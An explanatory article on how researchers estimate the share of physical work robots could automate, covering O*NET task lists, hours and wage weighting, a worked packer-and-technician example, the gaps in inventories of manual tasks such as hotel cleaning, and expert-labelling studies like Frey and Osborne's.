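# What share of physical labour could robots automate? How the estimates are made and why manual work is hard to inventory

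## What does a figure for the share of physical labour robots could do measure?

Economists, AI researchers and consultancies publish estimates of how much manual work robots could do. An estimate is usually a single percentage for one country. To calculate it, most researchers break jobs into tasks, decide whether a robot can do each task, and add up the hours people work on the tasks robots can do. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because the US Department of Labor maintains the most widely used list of tasks, O*NET, which describes about 900 occupations.

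Interest in the subject has grown with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. On their own, these models produce text and code, but much paid work consists of driving, lifting, cleaning and repairing. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a recent attempt to measure this physical work. It reports that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks, that those tasks fill 34% of all US working hours, and that robots are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks. These figures are consistent, but they differ widely because the researchers divide by different totals and require robots to pass different tests.

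### Robots, jobs and physical tasks

A robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person controlling each movement. Anthropic uses nearly the same definition. It excludes conveyor belts, which sense nothing, and cranes whose operators steer every lift. Simpler machines like these took over a great deal of manual work long ago. The figures leave that work out because they cover only what employers still pay people to do.

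A job is one person's position with an employer, and an occupation is a category of jobs with similar content, such as school bus driver. Tasks are the pieces of work inside an occupation. A physical task is paid work that requires moving, handling or operating something in the material world, which includes cooking in a restaurant but not at home. Many tasks are only partly physical. For example, a technician who inspects a boiler looks at it, opens it and writes down what is wrong. Researchers have to classify such a task as physical or not, and each one they classify as physical adds to the total from which a "share of physical work" is calculated.

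### Able to do it, cheaper at it, actually in use

People publicly discussing automation often confuse three claims: that a robot can do a task, that it can do the task for no more than a worker costs, and that employers already use robots for the task.

Technical feasibility means that a machine can do the task under stated conditions, whatever the cost. The conditions matter because a robot that sorts parcels in a building designed around it may be useless in the back room of a shop. Anthropic qualifies its three-quarters figure by saying that robots can do most of this work only in limited settings. Researchers often express feasibility as "exposure", a score for how far a technology's abilities match a task or a job. A high score is not a prediction of job losses. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a study of AI software, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) distinguish exposure from displacement,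 actual adoption and wage forecasts, and the same distinctions hold for robots.

A task is cost-competitive when a robot can do it for no more than the worker costs. This depends on the worker's pay as well as on the machine, so the same robot can make a task cost-competitive where wages are high but not where they are low.

Adoption is how much employers actually use robots, so researchers need records of what firms have bought and use to measure it. Judgements about tasks can't replace those records. Firms usually adopt a robot some time after it becomes cheaper than a worker, since they have to learn about it, finance it and rearrange the work around it. But a firm that cannot find staff, or wants to keep people away from a furnace, may buy a robot even if it costs more than a worker would.

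Some researchers combine two of these tests in one number. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to judge O*NET's tasks separately for 124 countries. They count a task as exposed if current technology can take over or reorganise a meaningful part of it "at sufficient quality, reliability, and effective cost". By that standard, 3.3% of tasks are exposed in South Sudan and 61.6% in China. The task list is the same in both countries, so the gap reflects local conditions, including cost. The figures also cover office software as well as robots. The 61.6% therefore doesn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's three-quarters.

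### Why economists count tasks

Treating the task as the unit goes back to a 2003 paper on computers by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. As Mouchel and colleagues summarise it, computers substitute for people in routine tasks and complement them in non-routine thinking and dealing with others. A task is routine in this sense if a programmer could write down the rules for doing it. A secretary's job includes both kinds of task, such as filing and handling an angry caller, so we can give a good answer to whether a computer can do the filing but not to whether it can replace the secretary.

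The 2003 division put manual work in both categories. Repetitive assembly was classed as routine, while truck driving and cleaning were classed as non-routine, and the three economists saw little scope for computers in those two jobs. Anthropic now ranks driving among the most exposed kinds of work. The 2003 assessment of driving is out of date, but a researcher can easily update it within the framework by rescoring the driving task and leaving the rest of the driver's job, such as loading and paperwork, as it was.

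A second reason to work from tasks is that one job title can cover different activities in different workplaces and countries, as Garg and colleagues point out. A farm worker may drive a harvester or pick strawberries by hand, and a single score for "farm worker" would be wrong about one of them. Not every study works from tasks. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, a review of methods written for the O*NET programme, mention Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 study as one that assessed occupations directly.

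### What O*NET contains

Putka and colleagues examined 19 core studies of AI and work, 16 of which used O*NET data in some way. The structure of O*NET therefore shapes much of this literature.

Version 30.2 of O*NET, described in its *Data Dictionary* (2026), has 1,016 occupation titles. Mouchel and colleagues count 923 with task lists, which contain 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. The newest version, 31.0, came out in August 2026 and has 18,838 pairs, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*. A task statement is a single sentence, such as "Conduct blood typing and antibody screening." Each entry belongs to one occupation, although a few sentences recur word for word in several.

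O*NET asks workers whether a task is relevant to their job, how important it is and how often they do it. A task is "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is 3.0 or more. All other rated tasks are "supplemental". The frequency scale has seven steps, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". In one sample record for a transport occupation, 61 workers answered and 83% of them chose "daily", but the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 96%. The scale doesn't record how many minutes a task takes, so researchers have to estimate time shares from other answers.

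O*NET links its task statements to 2,087 detailed work activities, which it groups into 332 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones. For example, the detailed activity "Design control systems for mechanical or other equipment" belongs to the intermediate activity "Design industrial systems or equipment". A researcher can save work by judging 332 activities instead of nearly 19,000 tasks, but each activity then gets a single verdict, even though the work it covers may be easy for a robot in one occupation and impossible in another.

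O*NET also describes the abilities that each occupation requires. Of the 52 abilities it covers, 21 are cognitive, 9 are physical (strength, endurance, flexibility, balance and coordination), 10 are psychomotor (manipulating and controlling objects) and 12 are sensory, so 31 concern the body or the senses. Each ability has two ratings per occupation, one for its importance and one for the level required. The file for O*NET version 30.2 has 92,976 such ratings, which works out to 894 occupations. A researcher can compare these ratings with what robots can do, but they describe whole occupations, so the comparison does not identify which hours of a nurse's work require steady hands.

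According to *O*NET Analyst Occupational Skills Ratings* (Tsacoumis and Willison, 2010), workers in an occupation, whom O*NET calls incumbents, supply the ratings for tasks, general work activities, knowledge and working conditions, while trained occupational analysts rate abilities and skills. In the O*NET sample records, eight analysts rate each ability. When an occupation is small or its workers are hard to find, experts take the workers' place. According to *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), a government filing about the survey, an expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have had some contact with the occupation in the past six months. As of August 2026, 912 occupations had data from workers or experts, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

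None of these people say whether a robot could do the work. O*NET's closest question is how automated a job already is. Researchers add the robot score themselves, and the disagreements between studies start at that step.

O*NET can describe a single occupation without weights, but a national figure needs them because there are more packers than cardiologists. The *Supporting Statement Part A* (2023), a companion filing, notes that O*NET builds its codes on the Standard Occupational Classification, which all federal agencies must use when they collect data on occupations. Researchers can therefore match a task list to the employment counts and wages that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes under the same code. The match is imperfect because O*NET splits some occupations more finely than the federal classification does. Acute care nurses, for example, have their own task list but share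 an employment count with other registered nurses, so researchers have to decide how to divide it. The counts also cover jobs rather than hours, so researchers who want hours must multiply by the average working week or assume that everyone works the same hours.

### The formula

With those parts in hand the calculation is short. For each occupation, take the total hours that people in it work. Multiply by the share of time that goes to each task, and by a robot score of 1 if a robot can do the task or 0 if it cannot. Add the results over all tasks and occupations, and divide by a chosen total. In symbols:

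$$S = \frac{\sum_k H_k \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\, r_{k,i}}{D}$$

Here $H_k$ is the hours worked in occupation $k$, $\pi_{k,i}$ is the share of those hours spent on task $i$ (the shares within an occupation add up to 1), $r_{k,i}$ is the robot score, and $D$ is the denominator. If $D$ is all hours worked, then $D = \sum_k H_k$. If $D$ is physical hours only, it is the sum of $H_k \pi_{k,i}$ over the physical tasks in every occupation.

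The inner sum, $\sum_i \pi_{k,i}\, r_{k,i}$, is the score of a single occupation. Mouchel and colleagues use the same expression for AI software, taking the time shares from an earlier estimate based on O*NET's relevance and frequency answers. They warn that the result is not the share of the occupation that machines will take over.

Scoring a task as 0 or 1 is crude because a robot may do only part of it well, such as packing rigid boxes but not soft bags. Researchers can allow values in between, but then they have to choose them. Mouchel and colleagues give half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or with image and video understanding. They found that their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the best-known earlier index depending on the size of this partial credit, and they think no data can settle what that size should be.

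### A worked example

Suppose an economy has 25 workers, each on a 40-hour week. Fifteen are packers, who earn $20 an hour, and ten are maintenance technicians, who earn $30. Together they do five tasks.

| Occupation | Task | Share of time | Hours per week | Physical | Robot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer | Pack goods into boxes | 80% | 480 | Yes | 1 |
| Packer | Record shipments on a computer | 20% | 120 | No | 0 |
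| Technician | Fetch parts from the storeroom | 10% | 40 | Yes | 1 |
| Technician | Repair machines | 60% | 240 | Yes | 0 |
| Technician | Write maintenance logs | 30% | 120 | No | 0 |

Robots can do the packing and the fetching, which take 520 hours. That is 52% of all 1,000 hours of work and 68% of the 760 hours of physical work.

Weighting by wages means multiplying each hour by its pay, in both the numerator and the denominator. Packing accounts for $9,600 and fetching for $1,200 of a total wage bill of $24,000, so the share is 45%. The share falls because most of the work the robots can do is lower-paid. A researcher without time data might instead count each task once. Robots can do two of the five tasks, which gives 40%.

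| Weighting | Share of all work | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|
| By hours | 52% | 68% |
| By wages | 45% | 60% |
| Each task counted once | 40% | 67% |

The robots are identical in all six cells. When the weights are also the same, multiplying the share of hours that are physical (76%) by the share of those hours robots can do (68%) gives the share of all hours robots can do (52%). The same arithmetic links two of the Anthropic figures. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports that physical tasks take up 46% of US working time and that robots can do 74% of it, which is 34% of all hours. Its headline sets 74% against 0.3%, but the 74% is a share of physical work and the 0.3% is a share of all job tasks, so the 0.3% should be compared with the 34%.

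Counting every task once is the weakest of these methods. Mouchel and colleagues object that a simple average treats a task people do all day the same as one they do occasionally. In the example, it would give the packers a score of 50% and the technicians 33%, while the time shares give 80% and 10%. The count also depends on how the task list is written. If "pack goods into boxes" is split into folding the box, filling it and sealing it, robots can do four tasks out of seven, or 57%, but the share of hours stays at 52% because the work is the same. In a national figure, an occupation with a few thousand workers may also have as many entries as one with millions. The country percentages of Garg and colleagues are shares of tasks, so the 61.6% for China does not mean that machines could take over 61.6% of Chinese working hours.

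The right denominator depends on the question. Hours suit estimates of how much human labour robots could save. Wages come closer to the value of that labour, at least as employers price it. A share of physical hours is useful for assessing robotics as a technology, but we can learn very little about the economy from it unless we also know what share of work is physical.

In the same example, suppose a packing robot costs $25 per hour of packer's work it replaces, and a self-driving storeroom cart costs $12 per hour of technician's work. The packing robot costs more than the packer, but the cart costs less than the technician, so only the 40 hours of fetching are cost-competitive, and the share of all hours drops from 52% to 4%. If employers have so far bought carts for a quarter of that work, robots are in use for 1% of all hours. A newspaper could report any of the three figures as "the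 share of work that robots can do", though strictly only the 52% fits that description.

### Why a share of tasks is not a share of jobs

Robots could do 52% of the hours of work, but this does not mean they could take over 13 of the 25 jobs. They could not take over any job whole, because both occupations include tasks that robots cannot do. A researcher who calls a job automatable when robots can do more than half of it would count all 15 packers and report 60% from the same table.

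A forecast of employment needs assumptions that the formula does not contain, about how employers would reorganise the remaining work and how much work there would be. The packers' computer records take 120 hours a week, enough for three full-time workers, so a firm that bought packing robots might keep three packers out of fifteen. That assumes the firm can gather the leftover work into a few jobs, which is hard if each packer records a shipment while packing it. It also assumes that the firm packs no more boxes than before. If cheaper packing brings in more orders, the firm may need more people for the records and more technicians for the repairs.

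A task list also omits part of a job. Putka and colleagues argue that a narrow focus on tasks may overstate AI's effect on whole occupations, because job performance includes what psychologists call contextual and adaptive behaviour, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind or coping when a delivery is late and half of it is wrong. Their argument is about AI in general, but it applies well to warehouses and building sites, where workers can spend much of the day on things no one would think to list as tasks.

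## Why is it hard to list all manual tasks and the time they take?

Before anyone assesses what robots can do, the formula needs a list of the tasks in each occupation and the share of working time each task takes. For manual work, both inputs are weaker than the size of O*NET suggests, because its task lists leave out much of what workers do and it has no task durations. One line from the list for hotel cleaners shows most of these difficulties.

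### One line from a cleaner's task list

About 1.36 million people worked as maids and housekeeping cleaners in the United States in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine, the database's public website. The database has a single list of 20 tasks for all of them, which is given in full on a companion site, O*NET Code Connector. One of the tasks is "Replenish supplies, such as drinking glasses, linens, writing supplies, and bathroom items."

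Researchers normally give that sentence a single score for automation by robots, even though in a hotel room it covers at least five kinds of handling. The breakdown below is only an illustration, because O*NET doesn't divide the task any further.

| Item | What the cleaner does | Handling and force | A possible exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking glass | Removes the used glass, checks a clean one for marks, sets it down | Rigid, slippery and breakable, so the grip must be light but secure | A guest has left contact lenses in the used glass |
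| Towels | Collects the wet ones, folds and hangs dry ones | Soft, with no fixed shape, and much heavier when wet | One of the towels belongs to the guest |
| Toilet roll | Judges how much is left, takes out the old roll, fits a new one | Pushes against a spring while lining up the holder | The holder has come off the wall |
| Shampoo | Checks how full each bottle is, replaces some, lines them up | Small bottles that tip over easily | The guest's own bottle looks like the hotel's |
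| Notepad | Checks for blank pages, replaces the pad | Thin and light, so it is easy to pick up two | The guest has written something on the top sheet |

The statement is compound because one verb covers several objects. A robot that could set out notepads but not hang towels would deserve a score between 0 and 1. Other entries join several verbs. One covers sorting clothes, loading washing machines, ironing and folding, which are very different problems for a robot. Even a researcher willing to give a partial score cannot know how much of the time goes to folding.

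Splitting the sentence into smaller tasks helps, but there is no obvious place to stop. Replenishing bathroom items includes replacing the toilet roll, which includes taking out the empty one, which includes reaching, squeezing the spring and pulling. No level is the correct one, but the choice of level affects the answer, because a robot may manage every motion separately and still fail to change the roll, for instance because it can't tell when a roll is nearly finished.

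The list omits both whole tasks and smaller actions. O*NET's definition of the occupation mentions making beds, but none of the 20 task statements does. The closest ones cover replenishing linens and turning mattresses, so a researcher could work through the whole list without asking whether a robot can make a bed. The list also leaves out things cleaners do between tasks, such as knocking and waiting for an answer, or changing the order of the rooms because a guest has slept late. O*NET's questions about working conditions cover some of this work. In the responses, 72% of these cleaners say they walk or run continually or almost continually, and 70% say the same of bending or twisting. But those answers describe the job as a whole, so researchers cannot assign the walking to any particular task.

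Cleaners also know things they would struggle to write down, such as how a towel feels when it is clean but not quite dry. Social scientists call this tacit skill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Maids and housekeeping cleaners* reports that in 2024, 71.3% of these workers needed no minimum education, but 99.3% needed on-the-job training. According to O*NET, the training takes from a few days to a few months, and an experienced worker usually shows the newcomer what to do. Task statements include very little of what the newcomer learns, so the low education requirement is a poor guide to how much a robot would have to learn.

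The same 20 lines also cover work in very different buildings. O*NET OnLine's *Industries* page places only 32% of these cleaners in accommodation and food services. Another 17% work in health care, and 24% work in "other services", a category that includes private households. Researchers have only one version of each task to score for all these settings. A chain hotel may have 200 nearly identical bathrooms with the towel rail in the same place, while a hospital has infection rules and a private home may have stairs, a dog and an unusual bathroom layout.

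Exceptions are even harder to list because each one is rare. Suppose a cleaner does 14 rooms a day and finds contact lenses in a glass in one room out of 1,000. The cleaner would see this about once every 71 working days and might not think to mention it in a survey. Across 100,000 such cleaners, it would happen 1,400 times a day. Dealing with it takes seconds, so it hardly affects the share of hours that robots could automate, but it matters a lot to a hotel manager deciding whether a robot can work unattended.

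### The missing hours

Researchers have to infer hours from O*NET's frequency answers. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), an MIT working paper, is the most thorough recent attempt, and estimates time shares for 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations. For each task, Bouquet and Sheffi take the proportion of workers who do it and convert each frequency answer into a number of times per year: 1 for "yearly or less", 260 for "daily", 780 for several times a day, and 2,080 for "hourly or more", which is once for every hour of a full-time year. They then average over all workers, counting zero for those who never do the task, to get the expected number of times a year. If 80% of cleaners restock supplies, and half of those answer "daily" and half several times a day, the average is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 780) = 416 times a year.

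To get from there to a share of time, one would ideally multiply by the duration of the task:

$$\pi_{k,i} = \frac{\mu_{k,i}\, d_{k,i}}{\sum_j \mu_{k,j}\, d_{k,j}}$$

Here $\mu_{k,i}$ is the number of times a year that a worker in occupation $k$ does task $i$, and $d_{k,i}$ is how long it takes each time. The sum runs over all tasks $j$ in the occupation. Since O*NET has no data on durations, Bouquet and Sheffi set every $d$ to 1. The estimated time share of a task is then the number of times a worker does it divided by the number of times they do any listed task.

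Estimating time from how often a task is done can give badly wrong results. Suppose a cleaner has only two tasks in an eight-hour day: restocking a bathroom once an hour, which takes two minutes each time, and vacuuming the corridors once, which takes an hour. The method would give restocking 89% of the time and vacuuming 11%, when the real shares are 21% and 79%. The scale's top category adds another error, because a cleaner who restocks three bathrooms an hour counts the same as one who restocks one.

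The paper's example of farm labour contractors also assumes that every task takes the same time each time it is done. Contractors pay wages an estimated 343 times a year and direct or drive workers to the fields 116 times, so paying wages is counted as 17.5% of their time and getting workers to the fields as 5.9%. If each trip took three times as long as each of the other tasks, its share would rise to about 16%.

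Bouquet and Sheffi test the assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. When they double the length of all non-routine tasks, the original shares still account for 86% of the variation in the new ones, but this falls to 56% when they multiply the length by five. They add that durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, whereas the frequency weights run from 1 to 2,080, so frequency should matter much more than duration.

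The test is weaker than it looks because it compares the method with a variant of itself, not with measured times. It also stretches all non-routine tasks by the same factor, so it cannot detect differences within that group. Ten to one is also a narrow range for manual work. On the housekeeping list, replacing a light bulb might take two minutes, while preparing a room for a meeting could easily take an hour. Bouquet and Sheffi list checking the durations against time-use surveys first among the next steps, but the best-known American survey records most paid work as a single block, so someone would probably have to collect new data.

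Timing most of the work might not take much data. In these estimates, the top 10% of tasks, about 850 of them, account for 61% of all labour input, so timing a few hundred tasks properly would cover over half of the work. But the ranking itself depends on the assumption that all tasks take equally long, so a survey team would also have to include some tasks that people do rarely but for hours at a time.

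Bouquet and Sheffi had a language model sort every task into one of six categories. Three are manual, and together they make up about 29% of labour input and 20% of the wage bill. Routine manual work makes up 11% of labour input, non-routine manual work 13%, and in-person service such as caregiving 5%.

That 29% is far below the 46% of working time that Anthropic classifies as physical. The two studies classify tasks differently. Bouquet and Sheffi allow each task only one category, so they may count a partly physical task, such as inspecting a boiler, as cognitive. After they dropped tasks with poor data and matched occupations to the census, their sample covered 65% of American labour input, and they leave out the self-employed, who include many plumbers and builders. If physical work were 29% of the total and robots could do the same share of it, Anthropic's estimate of the share of all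 working hours that robots could do would fall from 34% to 21%.

Tasks missing from the list cause a less visible error. The shares within an occupation have to add up to 1, so if making beds is missing from the list for hotel cleaners, the method spreads the hours they spend on it over the 20 tasks that are listed. If robots are good at those tasks and bad at making beds, the estimate will be too high.

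### Turning tasks into warehouse workers

Time shares are more useful when researchers multiply them by employment to estimate how much labour each task uses. If a task accounts for 10% of an occupation's time and 50,000 people work in the occupation, the task takes up the time of 5,000 full-time-equivalent workers. *Estimating the Task Content of Work* (Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi, 2025) makes this calculation for the roughly 2.2 million people who work inside American warehouses and similar sites.

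The analysis began with 20 occupations and 408 tasks. Removing tasks with incomplete ratings and matching the rest to employment statistics left 11 occupations and 167 tasks, so 59% of the tasks were lost, even in a sector that economists study closely. The remaining tasks were then grouped under O*NET's detailed work activities, with a task's workers divided evenly if the task belonged to more than one activity. The largest activity, "Move materials, equipment, or supplies", accounts for between 200,000 and 340,000 full-time equivalents, with 90% confidence. The ten largest activities together account for 54% of the workforce.

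The range of 140,000 people accounts for sampling error in the surveys but not for error from assuming that all tasks take equally long, so the real uncertainty is larger. The warehouse study makes the same assumption. The activity is also very broad. "Move materials, equipment, or supplies" is one of the 14 detailed activities for housekeeping cleaners too, so it covers both pushing a linen cart along a hotel corridor and moving a pallet in a warehouse.

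Managers can still use such numbers for rough planning. Bouquet and colleagues calculate that giving robots 10% of the moving would affect between 20,000 and 34,000 full-time equivalents, and giving them 60% would affect at least 120,000. *Estimating the task content of work* (Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi, 2026), the journal version, also reports about 370,000 full-time equivalents in the 15% of activities with the highest scores for exposure to AI. The working paper's abstract gave 380,000. More accurate task durations might change either number by much more than this difference.

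### Motion study and finer lists

Engineers have measured manual work in far more detail than O*NET does. In the early twentieth century, Frank and Lillian Gilbreth filmed workers and divided their work into about 18 elementary motions, such as search, grasp and hold. Others later added standard times, which engineers call predetermined motion times. Methods-Time Measurement, published in 1948, gives every reach, grasp, move and release a set time, in units of 0.036 seconds, that depends on things like the distance and how hard the object is to grip. An analyst can list the motions needed to change a toilet roll, add up their times and predict how long the job should take without a stopwatch.

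Time-and-motion studies could in principle supply the durations that O*NET lacks. But an analyst has to fix the method and the layout of the workplace before adding up the times, which is easier for an assembly line than for cleaning an unfamiliar bathroom. Analysts usually account for interruptions and exceptions by adding a percentage at the end. The result is how long the work should take a trained person, which may differ from how long it does take. The analysis is also slow. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, point out that such studies divided up single jobs and that none grew to cover a whole economy.

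Language models have made it easier to attempt such a list. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) used one to break O*NET's compound statements into pairs of a verb and an object. For example, "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became "acquire supplies", "distribute supplies" and "store supplies". The process produced 40,825 pairs, 15,989 of them distinct. They arranged the pairs in an ontology, a tree in which general activities such as "clean" branch into more specific ones. Human editors then corrected the tree.

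This deals with the compound statements. It also lets a researcher judge a general activity and apply that judgement to everything below it, changing it where needed. Applying judgements this way is risky for physical work because activities are grouped by the meaning of their verbs. Cai and colleagues give the example of a future robot that can put clothes on a person. The entries under "dress" list other places it might be useful, such as dressing patients, children, shop mannequins and cadavers. These tasks share a verb, but a robot dressing a two-year-old would have to cope with movement, unlike one dressing a mannequin. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not the only correct way to divide up work. They haven't yet added the steps within each activity, and the published tree doesn't include hours.

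Gao and Huang used four language models to break O*NET's detailed work activities into smaller steps. Each model wrote out the steps of every activity, then read all the drafts and wrote an improved version. The four models voted on which version was best, and Gao and Huang kept any version that got at least three votes. Three stronger models settled most of the remaining cases, and Gao and Huang discarded 126 activities on which the models could not agree. This produced 15,817 "micro-actions" for 1,961 activities, or about eight each.

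The instructions largely determined the figure of eight, because they called for between five and twelve steps. If they had called for thirty, the same activities would have produced several times as many micro-actions. As with the toilet roll, the number of actions counted across an economy depends on how finely each activity is divided.

The models also worked from text alone, with no workers taking part and nobody observing the work. Human annotators checked the labels that a program later attached to 150 of the micro-actions, but not whether the steps were right. Gao and Huang describe the sequences as standard scripts rather than observations. They warn that the sequences under-represent continuous vigilance, emotional labour and tacit adaptation, and that the micro-actions do not include durations.

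Their labels suggest a further bias. They classified each activity by its most common kind of step, labelling 1,070 as mostly linguistic and 322 as mostly embodied, meaning that the main difficulty is physical. The difference may partly reflect how much paperwork there is in the economy, but it may also reflect how people describe work in writing. Their opening example, a plumber repairing a burst pipe, includes receiving the request, taking down the address, reassuring the customer, collecting payment and filing the record. Cutting out the damaged section of pipe is one step, although it could take longer than all of those together.

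Video from cameras worn on workers' heads or chests would fill several of these gaps. It records how long tasks actually take, includes the walking and waiting, and would soon capture tasks that existing lists miss, such as bed-making. Robotics companies already collect such video, mostly to train robots, and a representative sample could also serve as an inventory of manual work.

The main difficulty with video is getting a representative sample, because firms that agree to cameras may differ from those that refuse, and hotel guests and hospital patients have good reasons to object. Someone still has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. An ordinary camera also can't measure how hard a cleaner squeezes a glass, and a damp towel may look just like a dry one. Rare exceptions take a lot of footage to capture. If one hotel room in 1,000 contains a pair of contact lenses and a cleaner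 does 14 rooms per shift, it would take about 71 shifts on average to film one pair.

### Work that leaves no written record

Researchers can study office work through chatbot conversations, but they have no similar record of manual work. When an accountant asks a chatbot to reconcile two spreadsheets, the request describes the task and the reply is often part of the work. The chatbot's owner can sort millions of such conversations into O*NET tasks, as several recent studies have done, and learn what people use AI for without surveying them. The conversations can also reveal tasks that O*NET has missed.

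Manual tasks are hard to list partly because they often leave no digital record. A cleaner can restock a bathroom without typing anything. Hotels and hospitals keep some records, and O*NET's list of software for the occupation includes inventory tracking and systems for managing hospital beds. Such systems can record that a room is ready or that the store is low on soap, but not what the cleaner did with the soap. If a plumber asks a chatbot why a boiler keeps losing pressure, the log contains the question but not the repair. Lists of AI products can also leave out physical work. Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 AI applications into their tree of activities, and none fell in the branch for acting on physical objects, because the website they used lists only digital products. They had to use robot sales for physical work.

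Surveys cover less of the work done outside registered employment because survey teams usually reach workers through employers. They are likely to miss a cleaner whom a family pays in cash, for example. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, found similar gaps in data on dangerous work. Some studies suggest that official databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries, and the records rarely separate formal from informal workers or one work activity from another.

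Informal work is a much larger part of the economy in poorer countries, and few of them have anything like O*NET, so researchers tend to borrow the American list. Garg and colleagues did so for their 124 countries. Their scores account for local conditions, but the tasks are still American. The housekeeping entry about laundry involves a washing machine, so a cleaner who washes sheets by hand in a tub has no matching task. The list also probably has no recognisable entry for sorting through a rubbish dump for metal to sell, which supports many people in some cities. A low exposure figure for a poor country may be right, but it is based on tasks that many people there don't do.

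### Does it make sense to list human tasks at all?

All these lists describe how people do the work now, but a machine doesn't have to do it the same way. A dishwasher, for example, sprays plates with water instead of rubbing them with a sponge. Often the cheapest way to automate a task is to change the workplace so that nobody needs to do it. Checking whether a robot could perform each human task on a list may therefore be the wrong way to judge what can be automated.

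Waste collection shows how new equipment can remove manual tasks even if robots can't do them. The RAI Institute lists collectors' tasks as inspecting the truck, driving it, coordinating with the crew, lifting bins and bags, spotting badly sorted waste and unloading at the end. American safety officials recommend trucks with an automated side loader, an arm that picks up bins while one worker controls it from the cab with a joystick. Under Anthropic's definition, the arm is probably not a robot, since a person steers it. A researcher could be right to score "lift bins and bags" as impossible for robots, yet these trucks would eliminate most of the lifting, and with only one worker there would be no crew to coordinate with.

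Hotels do the same on a smaller scale. Refillable wall dispensers replace small shampoo bottles, and bulbs that last for years have made "Replace light bulbs", another of the 20 housekeeping tasks, much less frequent. No robot score would have predicted these changes, because they didn't involve robots.

The objection is a strong reason not to treat a robot score as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to list human tasks. A city can't work out how many hours a side loader would save without knowing how many hours its crews spend lifting. Redesign also creates work. Someone has to refill the dispensers, and residents have to put their bins where the arm can reach them, which moves part of the task to people whom no labour survey counts. Redesign also depends on who controls the building. A hotel chain can put the same dispenser in every bathroom, but a plumber has to work with whatever pipes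 are already there.

The objection also applies more to detailed lists, because they follow the present human method more closely. After a hotel fits dispensers, "replenish bathroom items" still describes the work fairly, but "grasp the bottle" does not. The micro-actions that would be most useful for judging whether a robot can copy a worker are therefore the first to become obsolete when the workplace changes.

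A list could in principle separate the purpose of a task from the way people carry it out. The MIT Process Handbook, an older database on which Cai and colleagues build, did this for business processes. Selling a product always includes finding customers, but a firm that sells by email obtains address lists, while a shop has to attract people to come in. Cai and colleagues plan to add such alternatives to their tree. For manual work, a researcher would then also need the hours for each alternative, and there are no measured hours even for the method people use today.

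## How do researchers judge whether a robot could do a task?

Researchers have estimated the robot score in the formula by surveying roboticists, searching patents, comparing robots' capabilities with the abilities O*NET lists for each job and, increasingly, asking a language model. These methods give very different results for some kinds of work. Construction ranks at the top of one recent index and near the bottom of another, for reasons that have little to do with how well robots perform on building sites.

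### Seventy occupations labelled by hand

The best-known estimate comes from *The future of employment*, which Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations, giving each a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of it and a 0 if not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

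Three of the nine ratings concern physical work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces or awkward positions. The other six concern creativity and dealing with people. Frey and Osborne regarded dexterity as a bottleneck, so a job that needs a lot of it should be harder to automate. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%, and thought these jobs might be automated within a decade or two.

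In a 2016 paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to giving everyone in an occupation the same label. They used an international survey in which workers report their own tasks. They assigned each American respondent the Frey–Osborne probability for their occupation, estimated how it varied with the tasks and personal characteristics people reported, and used the result to calculate a new probability for each worker. Only 9% of US jobs had a probability of automation above 70%, and the average share across 21 countries was also 9%.

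Much of the drop from 47% to 9% comes from the 70% cut-off for high risk. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and an 80% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne would count all 1,000 as high risk. The OECD method estimates a probability for each worker. If those estimates run from 50% to 85% and only 100 workers are above 70%, it counts 100, even though the typical estimate may have fallen by only 15 points. The OECD figure isn't independent evidence about what machines can do, because it starts from the same 70 hand-made labels.

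### Asking 156 experts about individual tasks

Osborne himself later moved from occupations to tasks. In *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) asked 156 specialists in machine learning, robotics and related fields whether existing technology could automate the most important tasks of 70 occupations. The specialists rated each task from 1, "not automatable today", to 4, "completely automatable today". Their 4,599 ratings were too few to cover the economy, so Duckworth and colleagues trained a model on them to estimate scores for all 2,067 detailed work activities then in O*NET.

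Of the nine groups of activities, physical and manual activities had the highest average score, at 2.96. Reasoning and decision making averaged 2.44, and coordinating and managing 2.29. By occupation, production work scored 3.40, office work 3.30 and construction 2.74.

Manual work scored high partly because the question asked about any technology, not just robots. A conventional cutting machine counts, for example, and "cut fabrics" scored 3.93. But "sew materials" and "assemble garments or textile products" both scored higher, at 4.00, although people still guide the cloth by hand through most of the world's sewing machines. Duckworth and colleagues' model produced those scores for activities that the experts had not rated.

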